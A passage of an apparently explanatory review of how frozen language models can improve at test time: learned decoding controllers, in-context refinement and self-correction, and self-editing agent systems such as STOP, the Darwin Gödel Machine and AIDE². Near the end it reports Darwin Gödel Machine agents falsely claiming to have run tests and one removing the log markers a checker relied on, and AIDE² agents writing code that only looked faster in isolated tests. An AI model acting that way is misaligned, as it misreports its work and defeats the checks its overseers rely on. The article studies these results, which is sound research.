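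The training figures support the same conclusion. In two of the six settings the score fell as training went on, yet the controller beat static sampling by 28% and 46%. It must have done at least as well near the start, when it had learned little. A controller that picked settings at random from the same range would have been a useful comparison, because any lead over it would have to come from learning. The tables also give no margins of error, which matter with so few prompts.

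### Where the loop closes

Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a closed loop within each summary, in which reward signals evaluate intermediate outputs and the feedback informs later decoding decisions. In their experiments, however, the software scored each summary only after it was complete, so the score could not inform any decisions within that summary. Those decisions did depend on the text generated so far, which is part of the state.

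The scores were used between summaries to update the controller. In the notation used earlier, cₜ is the controller with its current weights and U is PPO, which produces a new controller from the old one and a batch of scores. This was ordinary training of a small network attached to a large frozen one. Once training ends, U no longer runs. The controller still responds to the model's activations and probabilities, but a poor summary no longer changes the controller's weights.

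Training could in principle continue during use, but ROUGE-L needs a reference summary, which a new article lacks. The other parts of the score need only the article and the generated summary. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that future versions could use a language model as a judge. It could score any summary, but with the usual risk of reward hacking.

The researchers say their work covers short-term improvement on a bounded task rather than long-term autonomous self-modification. They also say that both models are small by current standards and that they have not tested dialogue, code or reasoning. They argue that a learned controller is safer than changing the model's weights because an operator can switch it off.

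### One well-chosen temperature

Other researchers have compared adaptive settings with better fixed ones. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) studied the case where a system draws K answers and succeeds if any is correct. They tested four models with up to 20 billion parameters on code, mathematics and questions about what characters in a story believe. For each question, they typically drew 1,500 answers at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. For nearly every question, the success rate had a single peak as temperature rose, at a temperature that varied between questions.

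Using several temperatures seems to help mainly when the alternative is a single temperature fixed for all K. Orly and colleagues calculated the best possible mixture and found that it beat any one fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of K. Most of that advantage disappeared when they allowed the single temperature to depend on K.

Splitting attempts between specialised temperatures helps only when no shared temperature works reasonably well across the questions. Suppose the model solves question A 10% of the time at a temperature of 0.2 and question B 10% of the time at 1.0, and never solves either at the other's best setting. At 0.6 it solves each 6% of the time. Splitting ten attempts per question evenly between 0.2 and 1.0 gives each question five useful attempts and a 41% chance of being solved. Making all ten at 0.6 raises that chance to 46%.

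These results concern changes between answers, whereas Bhardwaj and colleagues changed the temperature within an answer. *The End of Manual Decoding* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is a closer comparison because it describes settings that change at every token. Wang, Ma and colleagues added two small networks to frozen models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, one to set the temperature and the other to set top-p. They trained the networks on correct solutions to mathematics problems, to make each next token of the solution more probable. Top-p normally has a sharp cut-off, which blocks this kind of training, so they used a gradual cut-off during training.

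Wang and colleagues compared their learned controllers with default sampling, in which temperature and top-p are both 1. Average accuracy on four mathematics contests rose by between 0.5 and 3.5 points, depending on the model. The controllers also helped on science questions, general knowledge, code and instruction-following, although they were trained only on mathematics. For one model, the paper reports an average gain of 4.4 points on these other tasks, but the four scores it lists imply a gain of only 1.6.

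The researchers then searched for the best fixed settings using the test questions themselves, an advantage no real user would have. The learned networks came within one point of these settings on every model and dataset. For one model, the best fixed settings were a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.9 on a mathematics contest, but 0.3 and 0.6 on science questions. The networks saved users from having to find such values for each task, but the results did not show that changing settings from token to token gives clearly better answers than using one good pair of fixed settings.

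### Can adaptive settings beat the best fixed one?

The strongest evidence that they can comes from *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding* (Su, Ye and colleagues, 2026). The paper trained controllers for Qwen3-4B, a frozen four-billion-parameter model, and rewarded only correct final answers to mathematics and programming problems. A controller therefore could not increase its reward by adding punctuation or changing an answer's length unless that also made the answer correct.

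One version picked a decoding method for each question and kept it for the whole answer. It scored 72.9% on the MATH benchmark of competition problems, compared with 71.7% for the best fixed method and 71.2% for a random mixture of the same methods. The margins of error are about ±1.2 points, so the improvement is uncertain. The gain over the best fixed method was 2.1 points with more varied prompts.

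Another version picked one of four temperatures for every token and was much more accurate. It scored 80.8% on MATH, compared with 71.3% for greedy decoding, the best fixed setting in that test. The controller was given the number of tokens it had left; without that information, it scored about 78%. Su and colleagues also trained a version that received only the entropy of the next-token probabilities. It scored 72.0%, hardly better than greedy decoding. The model's activations evidently contain useful information about which temperature to use, beyond how uncertain the next token is. Su and colleagues looked for a simple rule to describe what the controller had learned but did not find one.

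Training this version was unstable until Su and colleagues removed prompts that gave sparse or noisy rewards and ignored tokens to which the model already gave a probability above 0.95. Bhardwaj and colleagues, who used 100 prompts and a reward based partly on word overlap, may have had too little information to learn such a policy.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCRAT*, found much smaller benefits from temperature. Their controller sets the temperature and the maximum number of tokens the model may spend on reasoning. It makes a new decision only at natural breaks, such as the end of a sentence. They trained it on 19,620 recorded answers from Qwen3-4B and used it without retraining on three other models, the largest with 30 billion parameters.

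The controller shortened reasoning more than it improved accuracy. With it, the largest model's average accuracy across six benchmarks rose from 80.1% at the recommended temperature of 0.6 to 81.7%, and the average answer shrank from 2,205 tokens to 998. Luo and colleagues also compared the controller on Qwen3-4B with the fixed combination of temperature and limit that had done best on each of three benchmarks. The controller was 1.2 points more accurate and used 43% fewer tokens.

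When the controller could change only the temperature, accuracy was higher than at the recommended setting by 0.2 points on school mathematics, 0.4 on science questions and 1.5 on programming. The controller did worse when it made decisions at every token than when it made them at natural breaks, although the ten-point gain in Su and colleagues' experiment might suggest the opposite.

Several differences could account for this. Luo and colleagues' controller has no access to the model's activations, and the entropy-only test suggests that this is a serious handicap. It also learned from recordings made at fixed settings, so its training data didn't include the results of its own decisions. There was also less room to improve, because the same model with its reasoning mode on already scored 94.5% on a 500-problem subset of MATH. Repeating the token-by-token experiment on a model with a similarly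 high starting score would show whether the gain is still large.

Luo and colleagues also found that the controller sometimes ended the reasoning too early, because fluent but wrong reasoning can look confident. More accurate settings would not remove this weakness.

*Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) trains a temperature controller together with the language model. Because the model's weights also change, the method's gains are not evidence about what a controller can do for a frozen model.

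### Controllers for text written out of order

The largest recent gains involve masked diffusion models, a different kind of language model. Such a model starts with a row of blanks and predicts all of them at once. A decoding rule decides which predictions to keep, and the model then runs again with those words in place. Some rules can also turn a word back into a blank so the model can predict it again using the words around it. If the model runs only a few times, it must fill many blanks in each run, and words that seem plausible separately may not fit together.

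Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, trained a controller with about 600,000 parameters to choose the decoding settings for LLaDA-8B, a frozen model with eight billion. They first trained it to imitate choices based on reference solutions, then rewarded correct final answers. With 32 runs of the model per answer, accuracy on 1,819 mathematics problems was 58.5%, compared with 46.3% for the strongest existing rule. The result was consistent across three training runs. The advantage shrank as the number of model runs per answer increased, and at 256 the same controller scored 66.3%, below the best existing rule's 67.7%. A variant that worked on the answer in two blocks reached 68.2%.

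The controller also guided a different diffusion model, Dream-7B, without retraining. With 32 runs it scored 46.6%, compared with 27.4% for a rule based on the model's confidence. When the controller was free to decide how many words to reveal at each step, it learned to leave most of them blank until the last run and then fill them all at once, which made the answers worse. Zhang and colleagues therefore fixed the pace in advance and let the controller choose only which words to reveal.

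Shibaev, Biktimirov and colleagues (2026), in *ReMaRL*, trained an even smaller controller, with about 300,000 parameters, for the same frozen model. The controller starts as an exact copy of a simple rule that favours words in which the model has high confidence, and training adds corrections. In a test with eight runs per answer, the controller solved 50.0% of a set of school mathematics problems. A version that could not turn words back into blanks solved 38.3%, and one without access to the model's activations solved 45.1%.

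Shibaev and colleagues also tuned the simple rule by itself. Its only setting is a temperature that controls how randomly it chooses which positions to keep, and they picked the best of three values using training questions. With 16 runs per answer, the tuned rule came second on all four of their mathematics and programming benchmarks, ahead of every earlier method they compared, including other learned controllers. Their own controller came first on all four, so in this case learning improved on a well-chosen fixed setting.

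## Can a frozen model improve its answer by rereading earlier attempts?

A controller can also change the prompt instead of the decoding settings. In-context refinement puts a model's earlier attempt, or notes on it, into the prompt for the next attempt. *Beyond Self-Consistency* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simple version called In-Context RSI (recursive self-improvement). The paper's full method also trains the model's weights on the results, but In-Context RSI works by itself on a frozen model.

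### Eleven attempts in a row

The model first answers the question. The software then sends the question again with the full first solution, including its working, labelled "a previous attempt", and an instruction to solve the problem independently. The prompt doesn't indicate whether the earlier solution is right. Each later prompt includes only the most recent solution, and the system returns the answer from the eleventh attempt. No separate evaluator scores the solutions, so any judgment of an earlier solution happens while the model writes the next one.

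Wu and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3 on five mathematics competitions of about 30 questions each, with twelve runs per question.

| Model | First attempt | Eleventh attempt | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 34.84% | 39.73% | 4.89 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.76% | 64.33% | 8.57 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.10% | 66.31% | 6.21 |

The smallest model's accuracy fell on one competition, AIME 2025, from 37.78% to 36.67%. That is four fewer correct answers out of 360, which could easily be due to chance.

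Having more chances to get the right answer cannot explain the average gains, because the software returns the last attempt rather than the best one. If the eleven attempts were independent, the last would be no more accurate than the first.

The method also used less computation than voting. On AIME 2026 and HMMT 2026, the 4B model's fifth attempt was more accurate than a vote among ten independent answers, and the five attempts together generated 68.6% fewer tokens. Writing five answers instead of ten would save only 50% if all were equally long, so the second to fifth attempts must have averaged little more than half the length of the first. When both methods used about the same number of tokens, In-Context RSI scored 2.13 points higher. But its attempts have to run one after another, so with enough hardware to write ten answers at once, voting would finish in about a third of the time.

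### When the vote is wrong

One HMMT 2026 problem shows how rereading can succeed where voting fails. A stick of length 1 has one red end. Five times, someone picks a piece at random, with every piece equally likely, and cuts it in half. What is the expected length of the piece with the red end after the last cut?

After n cuts there are n + 1 pieces, so the next cut has a 1/(n + 1) chance of halving the red-ended piece. Its expected length E therefore follows

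E(n+1) = E(n) · (2n+1)/(2n+2)

Starting from E(0) = 1, the five factors are 1/2, 3/4, 5/6, 7/8 and 9/10. Their product is 63/256, or about 0.246.

Of eleven independent answers, three were 1/10, two were 1/32, two were the correct 63/256, and the other four were all different. A vote therefore picks 1/10. That answer comes from assuming that the red-ended piece has average length and that the last cut is certain to hit it. After four cuts the average length is 1/5, and half of that is 1/10.

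The In-Context RSI chain still gave 1/10 at its tenth attempt. At the eleventh, the model switched to calculating the expected sum of the pieces' squared lengths. Halving a piece of length ℓ replaces ℓ² with two squares that add up to ℓ²/2, so this sum follows the same formula as E and also reaches 63/256. If the software had stopped one attempt earlier, it would have returned the same wrong answer as the vote.

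In a second example, a geometry problem, the correction took two steps. In its tenth attempt, the model recalculated some coordinates and found the correct angle, about 74°, but still gave the earlier answer of 73°. In the eleventh, it gave the new angle as its final answer. A system that passed only final answers to the next attempt would have lost the tenth attempt's progress. Wu and colleagues selected both problems as illustrations, so the examples do not show how often such corrections happen.

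### Fixing and breaking

Wu and colleagues describe the chain with two rates. The fix rate f is the chance that a refinement turns a wrong answer into a correct one, and the break rate b is the chance that it turns a correct answer into a wrong one. If accₖ is the accuracy of attempt k, then

accₖ₊₁ = accₖ(1 − b) + (1 − accₖ)f

The first term counts correct answers that survive, and the second counts wrong answers that the model fixes. Accuracy stops changing when fixes and breaks are equally common, so that f(1 − acc) = b·acc. Solving for acc gives the limit

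acc∞ = f/(f + b)

Each refinement multiplies the remaining distance to this limit by 1 − f − b, so

accₖ = acc∞ + (1 − f − b)^(k−1) · (acc₁ − acc∞)

The starting accuracy has no effect on the limit. A model that starts below it improves, and one that starts above it gets worse.

On the two 2026 competitions, the 4B model's first attempt was correct 53.84% of the time. Each refinement fixed 3.84% of wrong answers (f) and broke 1.96% of correct ones (b). Out of 1,000 answers, about 538 start correct and 462 start wrong. The first refinement fixes about 18 and breaks about 11, which raises accuracy to 54.6%. At these rates, accuracy would approach a limit of 3.84/5.80, or 66.2%, where each refinement would fix about 13 answers and break about 13.

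The formula implies a plateau because each corrected answer leaves fewer wrong answers to fix and more correct ones to break. Every round uses the same weights and instructions, so nothing in the loop raises f or lowers b.

At these rates, ten refinements should close about 45% of the distance to the limit and bring accuracy to 59.4%. Observed accuracy was 63.59%, which the formula predicts only after about 26 refinements.

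One weakness of the calculation is that f and b are averages over questions that behave differently. Suppose that refinement has a 30% chance per round of fixing each of 20 wrong answers out of 100, and never fixes the other 80. The fix rate is 6% in the first round but only about 0.2% in the eleventh, because almost all the fixable answers are correct by then. Accuracy therefore rises quickly and flattens early. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived the same formula for a single question in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, and applied it to whole datasets by assuming that the average rates stay constant. They found that rates from one round predicted accuracy over five rounds well, but five rounds may be too few to expose the problem.

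But uneven rates cannot explain the whole discrepancy. Even if accuracy had stayed at its starting level, where fixes most outnumber breaks, ten rounds at the reported average rates would have added only 7.2 points, and the observed gain was 9.75. Wu and colleagues estimated the rates from a separate batch of runs, which may explain some of the difference. The height of the plateau is uncertain because it is sensitive to small errors in the rates. A break rate of 1.04% would match the observed accuracy, but it would also raise the limit from 66% to 79%.

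A plateau below 100% can still be useful. If f is larger than b for a particular question, more than half of the attempts in a very long chain will be correct, even if the first attempt almost never is. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) therefore votes among the last ten attempts. With an eight-billion-parameter model, this method solved five of nine AIME problems that voting over independent answers had missed. One took 80 refinements and about ten million tokens.

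### Does any extra text help?

Adding text to a prompt could change a model's answers for reasons unrelated to earlier reasoning. Wu and colleagues tested three alternatives on the same two competitions. The last column is calculated from each pair of rates using the formula above.

| Added to the question | Final accuracy | Fix rate | Break rate | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full previous solution, presented neutrally | 63.59% | 3.84% | 1.96% | 59.4% |
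| Only the previous final answer | 59.31% | 7.01% | 3.95% | 60.8% |
| Full solution, with an instruction to check and correct it | 60.43% | 2.12% | 1.24% | 56.5% |
| A solution to a different question | 50.61% | 14.43% | 13.80% | 51.2% |

With the unrelated solution, accuracy fell below the starting level of 53.84%, so extra text alone does not produce the gain. The fix rate was by far the highest, but only because the model had nothing relevant to build on and more or less started over each time. The model lost correct answers almost as often as it found them.

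Passing on only the final answer, without the working, doubled the rate at which the model replaced correct answers with wrong ones, which suggests that the working helps it keep a correct solution. Telling the model to check and correct its answers led it to fix fewer wrong answers and spoil fewer correct ones, and the drop in fixes had the larger effect.

The formula is close for the two versions with high rates and about four points too low for the two with low rates. Chance is a less convincing explanation because the shortfall is the same size in two separate tests.

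### A list of what to avoid

In-Context RSI discards everything except the latest solution. Zhuang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Test-time Recursive Thinking*, keep a growing list of lessons as well. Each round has three stages:

1. The model writes one or more solutions, each with a different strategy that it has chosen in advance, such as working backwards or using dynamic programming.
2. The model ranks the solutions and picks the best, without access to the correct answer.
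3. The model compares the rejected solutions with the chosen one, adds the mistakes to a list of "don'ts", and plans new strategies for the next round.

The list takes up less than 1.5% of the model's context even after 64 rounds. In an early test on mathematics, recording what to avoid worked better than recording what had succeeded.

Zhuang and colleagues ran 64 rounds on AIME 2025 with two large open models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B, and took a vote over the rounds. Both models solved all 30 problems, compared with 29 and 28, respectively, for votes among 64 independent answers. Across three runs per model, two of the six runs missed a problem.

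The programming results are more informative because they cover 203 hard problems from LiveCodeBench. The models wrote two programs per round for eight rounds. OpenAI's o4-mini improved from 63.5% to 73.9%, and o3 from 57.1% to 71.9%. Recursive self-aggregation, a competing method in which the model repeatedly combines several of its solutions into new ones, reached 70.4% with o4-mini and 69.7% with o3.

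For one problem, the model had to write a program that turns one string of 0s and 1s into another with the lowest total penalty, where each flip adds a larger penalty when the string contains more 1s. The first four rounds failed because the programs never touched 1s that were already in the right place. The list recorded this mistake, and in the fifth round the model wrote a program that temporarily changes some of those 1s to 0s, which lowers the penalty for the other flips. The method solved this problem and 35 others on which ten independent attempts had all failed.

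Most of the gain came from running code, however. The strategies and the list raised accuracy by 3.0 points for o4-mini and 4.5 for o3. Letting the model write and run its own tests added 7.4 points for o4-mini and 10.3 for o3. Zhuang and colleagues describe the method as working without external feedback, and it does not use the official tests to choose a program. But running a program shows what it does, which the model might have predicted wrongly. The tests it writes can still reflect a misunderstanding of the problem.

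The method also replaced many correct answers with wrong ones. By round eight, o4-mini had gone from wrong to right on 28% of the problems and from right to wrong on 15%. It had written at least one correct program for 78.8% of the problems, so better selection among its attempts could have added almost five percentage points to its accuracy.

### The dispute over self-correction

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known case against unaided revision. In its experiments, models answered a question, reviewed their answer and then answered again. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 89.0%. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 41.8%, partly because many wrong options looked relevant and the request for a review pushed the model towards them.

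"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" traces earlier reports of success to three flaws. One is that some experiments used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model never replaced a right answer with a wrong one and accuracy could not fall. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on common-sense questions this way. But each question has only five options, and replacing the model's wrong answers with random guesses among the remaining options would reach about 87.9% in two rounds.

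Other experiments gave revision more computation than the method they compared it with. When Huang and colleagues allowed each method nine answers, a debate among copies of GPT-3.5 scored 83.0% on school mathematics, while a simple vote scored 88.2%. The third flaw was a poor first prompt. In one writing task, the request for a revision contained instructions that the original request lacked. When the original request included them, the first answers scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

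Later work supports much of this criticism but not the general "cannot". Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested one round of revision on 29 open models and three tasks. Accuracy fell in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. Two of the results show how much the starting accuracy matters:

| | Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics | Llama-3.1-70B, reading comprehension |
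|---|---|---|
| Correct at first | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Wrong answers fixed | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Correct answers broken | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

Both models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The larger model changed a much smaller share of its correct answers to wrong ones, but it started with so many correct answers that it still lost more than it gained. The smaller model's initial score of 17.4% is far below its usual score on these problems, so its large gain may be partly due to the poor first prompt that Huang and colleagues warned about.

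The wording of the revision prompt also matters. Zhang compared five revision prompts on reading comprehension, using the same first answers from 11 models. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral prompt lowered it least. Wu and colleagues also favored neutral wording, but they found gains rather than losses. A long mathematical solution contains steps that a model can check, whereas a yes-or-no answer about a passage contains little that it can use in a revision.

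The type of task could also explain other disagreements. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues for asking where unaided revision works rather than whether it works in general. According to Chen and colleagues, unaided revision is still of some use where a model can recheck explicit constraints, such as a word limit, but almost all new revision systems use an outside signal. In *RefineBench* (2025), most models made no substantial progress after five turns of unaided revision but improved substantially when the prompt specified what to fix.

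### Feedback or just another try?

A model that receives feedback also gets another attempt, and that attempt alone may explain any improvement. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) separated the two effects in an experiment modelled on placebo trials. Small versions of Qwen2.5-Coder wrote programs for 378 tasks. If a program failed its tests, the model tried again with one of four prompts, for up to eight attempts in all. The table gives the share of tasks solved by any attempt.

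| Prompt for the next try | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original task only | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Plus the failed program and a notice that it is wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Plus the failed program and the test results | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with a request to diagnose the error first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

Test results seemed to help the smallest model, which scored 12.2 points higher with them than on a single attempt, but it scored 6.1 points lower than when it simply tried again. Verma attributes this to anchoring. When the prompt contained the failed program, between 33% and 68% of retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% when it did not. The disadvantage was smaller for models whose first attempts were better, and at 7B the differences were too small to be reliable.

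This is consistent with the results for In-Context RSI, because the two experiments favour different methods. Verma's tests identified a correct program whenever one appeared, which favours varied attempts. Wu and colleagues had no such tests and returned the last answer, so a method that kept more correct answers could do better even if its attempts were less varied.

Better feedback can improve answers much more than another attempt does. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) gave open models up to ten attempts at problems in four areas, with a checker that ended the process once an answer was correct. On olympiad mathematics, models that only reread their failed attempts reached 43.9%. Adding the model's own written feedback raised this to 48.6%, while feedback from the best available teacher model raised it to 60.5%. Across the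 four areas, a model's own feedback added between almost nothing and 8.7 points, and the best teacher's added roughly 10 to 17. The teacher gains are somewhat generous because Cupiał and colleagues picked the best teacher for each model after seeing the results.

Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, disagree more directly with Wu and colleagues. Gu's team found that when both methods produced the same number of answers, a vote among independent answers beat a chain of revisions on AIME 2025 for Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 and other models. Independent sampling also did better on programming problems.

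They tested three explanations for the gap. The vote was not the cause, because applying the same vote to the answers in a chain did not close the gap. Prompt length was not the cause either, since adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code did not significantly change Gemini's accuracy. The remaining explanation was a lack of exploration. Models wrote much less reasoning when the prompt contained an earlier solution, and their new solutions were more alike. The shorter attempts that save computation in In-Context RSI may therefore also be a sign that the model is copying earlier solutions.

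On mathematics, Gu and colleagues got better results from "Please re-answer" than from a request to find and correct problems, which again favours neutral wording. But even the better prompt did worse than voting. Gu and colleagues' Qwen3 models were larger than the 4B model on which Wu and colleagues compared chains with votes, and the questions and exact prompts also differed. Running both prompts on the same models and questions would show which of these differences matters.

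*Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (Rance, Pizzati and colleagues, 2026) measures how often chains get stuck. It defines an attractor as a group of similar answers that a chain is unlikely to leave once it has entered. Across 27 combinations of method, model and benchmark, 53.8% of chains had entered one within four rounds. This plateau differs from the one in the fix/break formula, where answers keep changing but fixes and breaks cancel out.

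Getting stuck on a correct answer is harmless, so Rance and colleagues checked how often chains got stuck on wrong ones. They compared pairs of chains that had worked on the same question and ended in attractors. In 15.4% of pairs, one attractor contained only wrong answers and the other did not. They estimate that escaping these wrong attractors could add at least 5.8 points to accuracy.

One remedy is to switch repeatedly between two frozen models, since an answer that traps one model (an "attractor") may not trap the other. Switching reduced the share of chains that hit an attractor by 21.2 percentage points. The share of problems for which the chains found a correct answer was also 3.3 percentage points higher than with independent sampling using the same amount of computation.

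## Can the procedure that makes the improvements be improved too?

When a frozen model rereads its own solutions, it follows the same instructions in every round, so it revises no more skilfully in the tenth round than in the first. In the notation used earlier, the update rule U turns one controller into the next but stays the same itself. Several research groups have tried to improve U as well, by writing it in a form that a language model with frozen weights can edit, such as program code or instructions.

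### A search with a fixed rule

Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve do not change U. Both run an evolutionary search over programs. A frozen model rewrites high-scoring programs from a pool, and an evaluator supplied by engineers scores the new versions.

After thousands of rounds the pool may contain much better programs, but the software still chooses parents and scores candidates as it did at the start. As a small exception, AlphaEvolve can let the model revise some of the instructions in its prompt. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that the procedure behind such searches is still largely designed by hand.

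AlphaEvolve has benefited indirectly from its own results. According to the Chinese technology writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* ("How does AI teach itself?"), AlphaEvolve found a 23% speedup for a piece of matrix-multiplication code used to train Gemini, the model it runs on. This shortened Gemini's training by about 1%. AlphaEvolve benefits only when a later training run produces new weights, and the speedup saves training time without changing how the search works.

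### A program that edits itself

The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), which Eric Zelikman and three colleagues published in 2023, applies the improving program to its own code. The improver I takes a program s, a scoring function u, and a language model M. The first version, I₀, prompts M for several improved versions of s and returns the one with the highest score.

I₀ is itself a short program, so it can take its own code as s. It then needs a way to score improvers. STOP scores an improver by running it on a set of tasks and averaging the scores of the programs it returns:

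ũ(I) = average of u(I(u, s, M)) over the tasks

Each improver then produces its successor:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(ũ, Iₜ₋₁, M)

Suppose the programs that I₀ returns score 60% on average. When I₀ is given its own code to improve, M might write a version that keeps the two best candidates and prompts M to revise both. If the programs this version returns average 66%, it becomes I₁, and I₁ rather than I₀ then searches for I₂. The evaluator ũ, the tasks and M stay the same.

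Zelikman and colleagues ran the loop mainly on a puzzle in which a program must infer a hidden rule from data containing errors. With GPT-4, average performance on new instances rose from round to round. GPT-4 wrote improvers that used well-known search methods, such as beam search and genetic algorithms, and an improver developed on this puzzle also beat I₀ on other tasks. With the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, average performance fell. Losses can compound in such a loop just as gains can, because each improver is used to produce the next one, even if it is worse than the one before.

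The researchers did not claim to have built the machine that Good described. They wrote that "this is not full recursive self-improvement" because the language model stays the same.

### Tests in place of proofs

STOP adopts a new improver because it scored well on some examples. The Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, has a much stricter condition. It rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite gives higher expected utility than leaving the code unchanged. If its assumptions about the world are correct, it never adopts a change that could have been expected to be harmful. But it must also reject every useful change that it cannot prove useful. Such proofs are rarely practical for real software, and nobody has built a full Gödel machine.

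The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) drops the proof and runs a test instead. It came from the company Sakana AI and Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia, and Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes it as a coding agent that rewrites its own code. The system keeps an archive of agents, all of them harnesses around a frozen model. In each round:

1. The software chooses an agent from the archive.
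2. That agent reads its own source code and records of tasks it failed, then edits the code.
3. The edited agent attempts a set of programming tasks.
4. If it still works, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

Keeping low-scoring versions can help the search escape dead ends, because an edit that does little at first may make a later one possible.

卡皮巴拉在硅谷 reports that the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had gained more precise editing tools and better handling of long contexts, and had also started writing several solutions and comparing them. Engineers add many of the same features to coding agents by hand.

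In a second experiment, the original agent made all the edits, so later agents could become better at programming but could not use that skill on the next edit. This version reached 39.0% on SWE-bench. About 19 of the 30 points therefore came without improving the improver. The other 11 are the best evidence from this experiment that improving it helps, though chance in the choice of parents and edits could account for some of them.

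Even in the full system, parts of U stayed fixed, including the rules for choosing parents and admitting agents to the archive. Srikanth and colleagues mention a 2026 successor, HyperAgents, which can also rewrite the routine that proposes its rewrites.

The benchmark test was also easier to fool than a proof. The agents sometimes falsely reported running tests, so the developers set up an experiment to reduce these reports, with a checker that detected them by looking for special markers in the agent's logs. One agent removed the markers, so the checker found nothing wrong although the problem remained.

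### High scorers with poor descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that agents that are better at programming are also better at improving agents, since editing an agent is a programming task. The Huxley–Gödel Machine, from a team that includes Schmidhuber, tested this and found that an agent's own score poorly predicts how well its descendants will perform. The system therefore chooses which agent to develop by the combined success of each agent's descendants.

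For example, suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks and agent B solves 24. Two edited versions of A solve 27 and 28, while two edited versions of B solve 31 and 35. A search that compares only the two agents' own scores would edit A rather than B. The Huxley–Gödel Machine would favour B, because B's edited versions solved 66 of 120 tasks in total and A's solved only 55.

The finding makes evidence of self-improvement harder to interpret. A rising benchmark score shows that a system is producing better agents, but those agents may be no better at producing the next ones. To find out, researchers have to use an improved agent to produce new agents and compare the results with those of the agent it replaces.

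### Eight days of rewriting

Srikanth and colleagues at the start-up Weco made that comparison with a system called AIDE², which has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on a measurable task, such as training a small model to be as accurate as possible, until it has spent a fixed budget in dollars. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the grades of earlier research agents and rewrites the code of the best one so far.

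During a task, the research agent uses a public score to improve its solution. The software then scores the final solution on private data that the agent never sees, averages the results over all tasks, and keeps a rewrite only if this average beats the previous best. Because the budget is fixed, an agent cannot win just by using more resources.

In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the software accepted seven. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which engineers had developed over two years, scored 0.749. In two further runs, the software accepted two and four rewrites.

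The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence by itself. If all 100 agents were equally good and their grades differed only by chance, the kth grade would be the highest so far with probability 1/k, so we would expect 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 4.2, acceptances. Results on benchmarks not used to choose the rewrites are more informative. The table compares the starting agent, the agents accepted at steps 47 and 85, and the production agent.

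| Benchmark | Start | Step 47 | Step 85 | Production agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench, programming contests | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench, machine-learning contests | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench, research code | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2, weather forecasting | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The agent from step 85 beat the starting agent in every evaluation, so the rewrites were real improvements. Its lead over the production agent is clear on ALE-Bench, but its leads on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench are small enough that they could be due to chance. The weather result comes from three runs on a single task. Most of the improvement came by step 47, and only the ALE-Bench score rose noticeably in the second half of the run.

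The starting agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution. The final agent divides its effort among five strategies, such as "conservative" and "aggressive rewrite", favouring those that have done well but still trying the others. Every five steps, it develops the best solution so far under a different strategy. It also replaces the full history in its prompts with a short summary, which made the typical prompt about 50 times shorter on two of the four benchmarks. Shorter prompts can leave room for more attempts within a fixed budget.

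Other changes had no effect. For example, one rule was meant to stop the agent from choosing a solution whose high score was a fluke, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed the test runs, they found that the rule had never changed a choice. They say it is unclear which parts of the final agent's code matter.

A scoring program for one of the tasks crashed on every test case if a single case failed. One rewrite added a patch that prevented this, and the patch was in the final agent's code. The repair was legitimate, but it may have contributed to the rise in grade without making the agent better at research. It also shows that the research agent's code could affect how the software scored its work.

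Cheating became less common during the run, although the grade did not measure it. Srikanth and colleagues asked agents to write faster code for graphics chips, then checked whether the code was still faster inside a real training program. The starting agent's code was faster only in the isolated test in 55% of 38 cases, compared with 32% for the final agent and 39% for the production agent. The final and production agents differ by only about three cases.

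### Putting the improved agent in charge

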